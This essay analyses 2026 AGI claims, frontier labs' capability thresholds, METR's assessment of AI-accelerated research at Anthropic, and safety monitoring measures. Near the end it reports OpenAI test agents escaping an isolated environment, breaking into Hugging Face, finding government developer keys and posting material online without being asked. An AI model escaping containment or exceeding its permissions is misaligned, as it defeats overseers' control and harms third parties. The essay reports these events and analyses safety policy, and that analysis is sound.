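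These remarks are hard to test. "We're there" is a claim about what OpenAI has built, "the AGI era" about a period of history, and the remark about most people's thresholds is a prediction about opinion. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) compares the claim about an era to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked many features of later ones. On that reading, Brockman could be right about the era even if Astra is not AGI.

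OpenAI as a company claimed less than its president, Brockman. In its launch post, it calls Astra the most intelligent model in the world but does not call it AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that the company was not officially claiming AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, instead writes that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and quotes the charter's definition alongside. But in his reported remarks, Brockman does not claim that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

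Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on Sunday, September 6, that "AGI has arrived." According to the Free Press Journal, he congratulated OpenAI, pointed to its models' progress over four years and credited Nvidia's hardware, with 400,000 more of the company's chips due to come online. TechSpot (2026) notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Investors apparently didn't care, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) tries to explain why.

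### Comparing the claims with proposed tests

On September 10, the AGI Society published its assessment of both claims. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed.

Some of these tests have very different requirements. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it, while the coffee test requires a robot. For the Lovelace and Turing tests, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The test closest to OpenAI's charter is probably the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures how many jobs a machine could do acceptably, out of those that people ordinarily do.

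Astra had direct results on newer benchmarks for reasoning, computer use, programming, science and professional work. Its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 attracted the most attention, but Franzen points out that an Nvidia agent system had already reached 100% on the benchmark's public games in August. The AGI Society's list is most useful for showing how many kinds of evidence were missing. Nobody can use it to settle whether Astra is AGI without first deciding which of the tests matter.

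A few months earlier, Aguilera Briones had examined a similar claim, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five kinds of definition in the paper, only the kind based on performance on a set of tasks supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological testing and the efficiency of learning did not. The verdict under economic definitions like the charter's was "indeterminate" without evidence that AI can take over people's work.

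The paper's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and Astra would do better on some measures, but the finding about economic definitions still applies. Showing that Astra meets OpenAI's definition would take a broad, occupation-by-occupation comparison with human workers, not just better benchmark scores. OpenAI did not offer that comparison at the launch.

The paper also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, and who can check or appeal it. The answers for Huang's claim are poor, since he named no definition, nobody certified the result, and his company sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Outsiders therefore need some reason other than his word to accept the claim, although, as Aguilera Briones points out, having an interest in a verdict doesn't make it false.

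### The skeptics' replies

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and advisory firm Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester agrees that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped develop the ten-domain definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, then judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks some of those tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

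Forrester has a point about the prize-level tasks in the bet, and Marcus's switch of criteria made his argument less tidy. But Marcus would probably have reached the same verdict with the ten-domain definition, because AI's long-term memory is weak.

Other researchers who responded used quite different definitions. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published by Scientific American two weeks after the launch, Ben Goertzel says that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks that a truly intelligent system would be compact and would not need to read the entire internet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disagrees with both of them and with OpenAI's timing. He argues that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models,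 because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats generality and performance as separate, so he counts the early language models as general even though they were not very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task.

Goertzel's and Bach's objections are weak if the question is whether Astra meets the AGI definition in OpenAI's charter. An employer may well prefer a worker who does the same job faster, so a system can outperform people at economically valuable work by being faster. The definition also doesn't depend on how much a system had to read. Agüera y Arcas's early language models, however, would clearly fail it, because they did not outperform people at most work.

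Bauschard's objection does fit the charter: the public evidence does not show that Astra is superior at most economically valuable work. AI's low scores on office work and freelance projects, described earlier, support this. Neither test represents the whole economy, and Astra may do better in some occupations than in others. But a system that outperformed people at most paid work should score higher on computer work, especially since it would have to make up for all the physical jobs it cannot do.

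### What the launch changed

The launch did not change any contract. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have sent the question to the expert panel, and exclusive rights and revenue payments would have depended on the answer. Brockman's personal belief would not have been enough to start that process. By September 2026, even a formal declaration would not have affected the payments. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it. Brockman may have been able to speak so freely because Microsoft no longer had a reason to object.

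OpenAI did not invoke its pledge to assist a competitor either. Taken literally, Brockman's remarks would mean that OpenAI never has to stop competing, because no other project can come close to building AGI first if OpenAI has already built it. OpenAI has not publicly drawn that conclusion, but the possibility shows a flaw in the pledge. The pledge was meant to prevent a dangerous race, and a race can continue long after someone declares that the first AGI exists.

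The launch did come with new safeguards, but these had a different trigger. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That level is a capability threshold, which is the level of one named ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for a response. According to Fried, a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

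OpenAI had direct evidence for this. Its launch post reports that Astra, running without its usual safeguards, used previously unknown flaws to control what code hardened web browsers ran. It also solved 88% of the tasks in a test of working out a program's logic without its source code, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI acted on the cybersecurity threshold before anyone mentioned the AGI era. After determining that Astra could reach the Critical level, it first slowed the model's release to allow more safety testing. By September 1 it was planning to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI also added a system that monitors the reasoning and actions of Astra-class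 models and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorized.

Astra met this condition while still failing more than half the tasks in a test of office work. If OpenAI had tied the same safeguards to its charter's definition of AGI, it would first have had to settle the argument about "most" work, and on the available evidence Astra would not have met the definition.

Governments did not treat the launch as a special event either. OpenAI let the US government review Astra before the release, but Forlini reports that it did so under a voluntary agreement whose details are not public. Constantin adds in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) that the American review is not advance clearance and that the European Union has no check before release. OpenAI therefore needed no government's permission to release Astra, whether or not it was AGI.

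On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release a newer model, Astra 6.1. OpenAI withheld the model because it had failed to meet safety standards in internal testing, which the company could judge without deciding whether it had built AGI.

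## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities while the model was still failing at much office work, because its threshold covered only one ability. Anthropic has a similar threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, it wrote that it had met this threshold, although it did not think its newest model was close to replacing its researchers. AI's weaknesses at unrelated tasks could not delay the decision that the threshold had been met. But Anthropic still had to judge how fast AI was improving and why, and outsiders have seen little of the evidence.

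### How the policy defines the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has separate thresholds for AI that helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps well-funded teams invent new ones, AI that could sabotage the organizations relying on it, and AI that automates research. An AI model can meet any one of these thresholds without meeting the others.

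The research threshold covers fields where very rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it thinks this field suits AI's current strengths and is easier to measure than the others, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

AI can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

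- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

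The replacement condition is an "all" rule limited to the work of one group of employees. If AI could do everything except choose which experiments to run, Anthropic would still need people to choose them, and AI would not meet the condition. The acceleration condition is more like the AI Futures Project's milestones, because a weakness matters only as far as it slows research.

To count as a doubling, the current pace must be twice the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI was helping much. Suppose a score used to rise by 10 points a year on average but by 12 in its best stretch. A rise of 20 points a year would be double the average but only 1.67 times the best, so the score would have to rise by 24 points a year to qualify.

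The words "or expect" make the threshold less strict. Benchmark scores become available only after the research behind a model is finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a company that waits for the scores may therefore make its safety decision after the research the decision was meant to govern. A forecast avoids this delay but is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark result.

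### Faster progress and faster researchers

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. The February 2026 version of the policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, and it reworded the threshold in April.

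The policy illustrates this with a company that each year triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so the company trains each year's models with the equivalent of 9 times the previous year's computing power. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, and the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling their labor would not triple the rate at which algorithms improve. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. If AI multiplies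 research labor by *L* and computing power grows at its old rate, the policy's example gives

speed-up in overall progress = (1 + √*L*) / 2

Doubling researchers' productivity (*L* = 2) therefore speeds up overall progress by only about 21%. Doubling progress takes *L* = 9.

Cotra estimates that labor had to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9 for progress to double at first, and perhaps by 10 today, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which only weakly supports the estimate because employees tend to overstate how much AI helps them and Cotra's model is very simple.

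Anthropic's code output is another clue. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, making researchers two or three times as productive would have sped up overall progress by only about 20 to 40% under the formula, far short of the threshold.

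### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess its models against these dangers. In its February report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It criticized Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

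METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Overlooking this is the same mistake as waiting for AI to master every task, except that the tasks here are all within AI research.

The next report, on August 14, covered February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) suggests that the company sounded less sure of this than before. Models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company also reported signs of acceleration in automated research. It had a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release,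 but it was not slowing development broadly.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

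Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate, but "about 2" would have shown readers how close the company was to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

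### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's broader investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also shared internal figures on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

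The public part of METR's case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since. Its main estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, so the past year brought nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
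|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The second row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models are essential evidence, because data from public models alone could still fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

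METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result depends heavily on method, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than double, but the policy requires only that AI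 be a substantial cause of the doubling.

Readers cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. It also cautioned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle the question.

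The concern about competitors is reasonable, since a method that speeds up AI research would be among the most valuable secrets a developer could have. But secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgment, and the public numbers alone are consistent with speed-ups well below a factor of 2.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, concluded on November 6 that the threshold "has already been crossed". METR's data make this plausible but do not establish it. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest stretch before AI was helping much. METR's finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, while the policy covers AI's capabilities as a whole. That limit is easy to overlook, as when Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly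 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by describing Anthropic's development as around twice as fast as a year ago, without mentioning the kind of task.

Many researchers had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR published.

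### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies doing this must file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that warns investors about risks. Zinner compared the three versions that Anthropic filed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
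| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

In the last of these, Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. It also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

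The last two statements can both be true because one is about a model and the other is about the company's progress. A system card describes the abilities and risks of a particular model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff. A rate of progress is measured across a series of models, and Anthropic can decide that it expects the rate to double even if no released model shows this yet.

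For example, suppose that the threshold is 20 points of progress a year, results up to Mythos 5.2 show 19, and Anthropic expects an unfinished model to raise the rate to 23. Anthropic could honestly report in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it had not yet met the threshold, and report in a filing the next day that it had met it on the basis of expected progress.

This makes the statements compatible, but it does not show that the forecast was good. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the material that METR could not share. There is also uncertainty about current models. If recent progress was already 1.9 times as fast as the old rate, Anthropic needed to forecast only a small further increase.

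Anthropic could have had financial motives both for delaying the decision and for making it. Admitting that it had reached a danger threshold might worry investors, though they might also pay more for a company whose AI is speeding up its research. These possible motives aren't evidence about whether the forecast is right, but they are a reason to want someone outside the company to check it.

### Strong coding, weaker judgment

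AI's abilities are also uneven within AI research. According to Infobae's account of the October filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

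The difference between 90% and 26% is understandable because writing the code for an experiment is only part of research. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on automated research, Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It can also work out a method for an underspecified engineering problem. But it is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. Anthropic describes this weakness as the gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor.

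Slow steps limit how much the fast ones can help. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI now makes it 45 times as fast. Work that took 100 hours would take about 51, making the researcher just under twice as productive. By the formula above, overall progress would be only about 20% faster. Researchers can do somewhat better by choosing projects that need a lot of code. Even so, if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must be helping with much more than writing code.

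It is uncertain how quickly the remaining gap will close. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The timing depends heavily on the curve used. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. Using either curve means assuming that choosing research directions will be no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over.

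Uneven ability also makes the threshold hard to measure. The AECI combines scores on benchmarks, which mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. If progress is twice as fast as before on those tasks but only 1.2 times as fast on open-ended work, weighting the two equally gives a speed-up of 1.6. The policy does not specify the weights. The abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues note in the title of their November update.

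Still, the acceleration condition works much better than the replacement condition when AI abilities are uneven. Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold while its latest model was apparently far from able to replace its researchers. If the policy had included only the replacement condition, AI's weak judgment about research goals would have kept Anthropic from meeting the threshold, no matter how much AI sped up the rest of the work.

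### What the policy requires

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". It will assess Claude's behavior systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings. It will also improve its internal testing until its staff are better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined.

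Anthropic also promises to publish risk reports on this work, with a review by at least one independent expert. The company had launched the security research projects by April, well before the determination, so meeting the threshold added pressure to finish them.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop or slow its research. The company lists stronger measures that it thinks all leading developers should take, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these measures, developers would have to make a strong case that even a top-tier state could not steal their models, that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models had not acquired dangerous goals. Because AI may have produced much of the evidence by then, developers would also have to consider whether AI had tampered with it.

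Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that other developers are following the same rules, and it can still choose to pause at any time.

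That argument is a good reason to want industry-wide rules, but a less convincing reason to have no stopping point, because Anthropic is among the leading developers and its own progress adds to the competitive pressure on the others. Even a threshold that takes effect at the right time may do little if the action it triggers is weak.

### What changed after the determination

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow. It also warned investors that it might lose visibility into parts of its research as AI took on more of the work, and that some of those processes might be difficult for people to understand and control.

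The news reached a wider audience about a week later. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of the coverage, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market debut. As far as that coverage shows, the share sale went ahead on schedule, with trading due to begin on November 19.

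On November 18 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage.

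*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports part of that criticism. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as making self-improvement the core business plan, with Anthropic predicting that it would lose to rivals without it. The company was willing to let outside evaluators work inside it, but not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, so the company's public warnings and its business plan are consistent only if it believes that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

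Other critics want more disclosure. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for giving METR access but thinks Congress should obtain the full report, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. This would be a sensible compromise if Congress could keep the technical details secret, because legislators could check the forecast without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

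### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treat AI self-improvement as a separate danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels. AI reaches the "High" level when it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level covers fully automated AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for accelerating AI research and another for automating it.

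| Developer and version | Faster progress | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the earlier rate, observed or expected | All the company's research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any Google team that works on improving AI |

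All three developers count either faster progress or the replacement of researchers as meeting their thresholds, so none of them has to wait for AI to master unrelated work. But the speed-up they require differs. A speed-up of 1.9 is arguably enough for Google DeepMind, which gives no number, but it is only close to Anthropic's threshold and less than half of what OpenAI's "Critical" level requires. Google DeepMind's wording also covers only acceleration that has already happened, so a forecast like Anthropic's would not meet it.

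The companies' responses also differ. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI committed to halting development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic acts at a much lower speed-up but does not promise to halt development. A company that combined Anthropic's lower threshold with OpenAI's commitment to halt would have had to stop development in November.

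## Whether all-tasks criteria delay action

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each concluded that AI had reached a threshold for one kind of ability, and OpenAI restricted a model as a result. No condition requiring AI to be good at everything had a comparable effect. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Condition | Rule | State in December 2026 | Action attached | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
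| Metaculus's two AGI questions | One system passes four tests | All | Both open | Question resolves | None |
| Ten-domain definition | 100% in every domain | All | Probably unmet | None | None |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | AI does eight of ten tasks | Most | Undecided | Loser pays a charity | None |
| OpenAI's charter | A careful rival will probably build AGI soon | Most | Disputed | Stop competing and assist | None |
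| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | AGI, first defined by profit | Unpublished | Dropped in April | Microsoft loses rights | None |
| OpenAI's perplexity proposal | Prediction score reaches a limit | Average | No limit agreed | Stop training | None |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold | "Critical" hacking ability | One ability | Met | Stronger safeguards | Slower release, limited access, monitoring |
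| Anthropic's research threshold | AI replaces researchers or doubles progress | One ability | Met, on expected progress | Security projects and reports | Projects under way, no slowdown |

Neither of the "all" rules in the table had a safeguard attached to it, so neither can have delayed one. The closest case to a delayed safeguard is OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, which depends on a definition covering "most" work and on OpenAI's own forecast.

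Two weaker claims remain. The first is that a safeguard tied to an all-tasks definition would start too late, which the events of 2026 help to test. The second is that people put off precautions because they think the danger begins with AGI. This may well happen, but it is hard to document because companies and legislatures that do nothing rarely explain why.

### Harm before AGI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in late September Sam Altman still called this the most severe event OpenAI had seen. By then, OpenAI had found other cases from the summer. Some agents had come across developer keys for data at the US Department of Education, though they gathered only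 public information. Others had taken freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

The agents did all this without meeting the strict definitions of AGI. Breaking into a company's computers did not require them to assemble a model car or remember what they had worked on a month earlier.

AI has also become very good at finding flaws in software. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for 2026 by November 13. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August.

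These numbers measure ability better than harm, because many of the people looking for flaws want to fix them. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, roughly the same share as before. For flaws that AI discovered, the share was about 1% in July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). In September Microsoft fixed 974 flaws, its largest batch up to then, and attackers were already using only two of them. Dustin Childs, a security researcher at Trend Micro, said there had been no matching spike in active exploits "yet" (quoted in CyberScoop).

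However, a steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws from 2025 and 1,400 of those from 2026. Google's narrower count reached 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a 67% faster pace. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study the patches that software makers publish, and then attacking anyone who has not yet installed them. The harm is therefore probably growing, though more slowly than the raw number of flaws might suggest.

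A safeguard against AI-assisted hacking that took effect only once AI met an all-tasks definition of AGI would have come too late for all of this. The case for a separate hacking trigger is therefore strong, but there is much less evidence that anyone postponed a safeguard because AGI had not arrived.

### Toner's case for naming the milestone

In a 2026 essay, Toner argues that uneven abilities have made the term AGI useless for most purposes. When AI was far below human level at nearly everything, the differences between definitions hardly mattered, because AI might have satisfied them all at about the same time. Now that AI is much better at some tasks than others, it may satisfy one definition years before another. One speaker may use the term for a 2025 chatbot with web search, and another for AI that could run civilization without humans.

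Toner recommends that people who expect AI to transform the world at some point should name the milestone they have in mind and explain why it matters. The essay gives four examples:

- fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion, with AI rapidly improving AI
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job loss
- self-sufficient AI, as in Cotra's milestone, which could dispense with people
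- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason, which should change how people treat it

Someone who fears an intelligence explosion wants strict controls inside AI laboratories, while someone who fears job loss wants support for workers. If both make their plans depend on "AGI", each has to wait for the outcome of an argument that is mostly about other things. Triggers based on their own milestones are better because they let the two act at different times.

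A specific milestone can still come too late. To be self-sufficient, AI would need to do nearly all the tasks that keep an economy running. To be as adaptable as people, it would need to learn from long experience, which is one of its most persistent weaknesses. Either milestone would mark the start of the change people wanted to prepare for. A planner who follows Toner's advice therefore also has to pick an earlier warning sign for each milestone, or act on a forecast as Anthropic did.

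People can also stretch a new term as easily as an old one. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because it is still distant enough to be a useful term, though as fuzzy as "AGI". A reader replied that misleading definitions of that word were already appearing. This is a good objection to any one-word label, but a weaker one to a described milestone, such as a company that could do its AI research without any researchers, because people who disagree about that can at least see what they disagree about.

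### "Not an actionable event"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that a company's announcement of AGI, by any definition, would not be "an actionable event" for businesses, policymakers or safety. If they are right, an all-tasks definition doesn't delay any worthwhile action, because nobody should be using AGI as a trigger.

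Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and the bomb changed the world almost at once. They argue that no level of AI ability has special significance, so there will be no comparable event to observe. They expect the economic effects to take decades, because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize, and legislators have to write new rules. Electricity and computers also took decades to spread.

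Their argument about safety depends on distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, while power is how much it can change in the world, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They argue that people can choose to keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have good commercial reasons to do so.

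The launch of GPT-6 Astra supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of announcements, since OpenAI's president thought AGI had arrived and no contract or safeguard changed as a result. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder for them to explain, because nobody gave OpenAI's agents the power to enter another company's systems, and the agents used their capability to get it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had built a poor enclosure and later built a better one, which is the kind of design choice they mean. But a more capable agent needs a stronger enclosure, so anyone deciding how much protection to build has to consider capability.

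Slow adoption also protects people from some harms much better than from others. It does less to prevent crime, because a criminal who wants to rob a bank needs only one working tool and no one's approval, even if the bank itself may need ten years to reorganize around AI.

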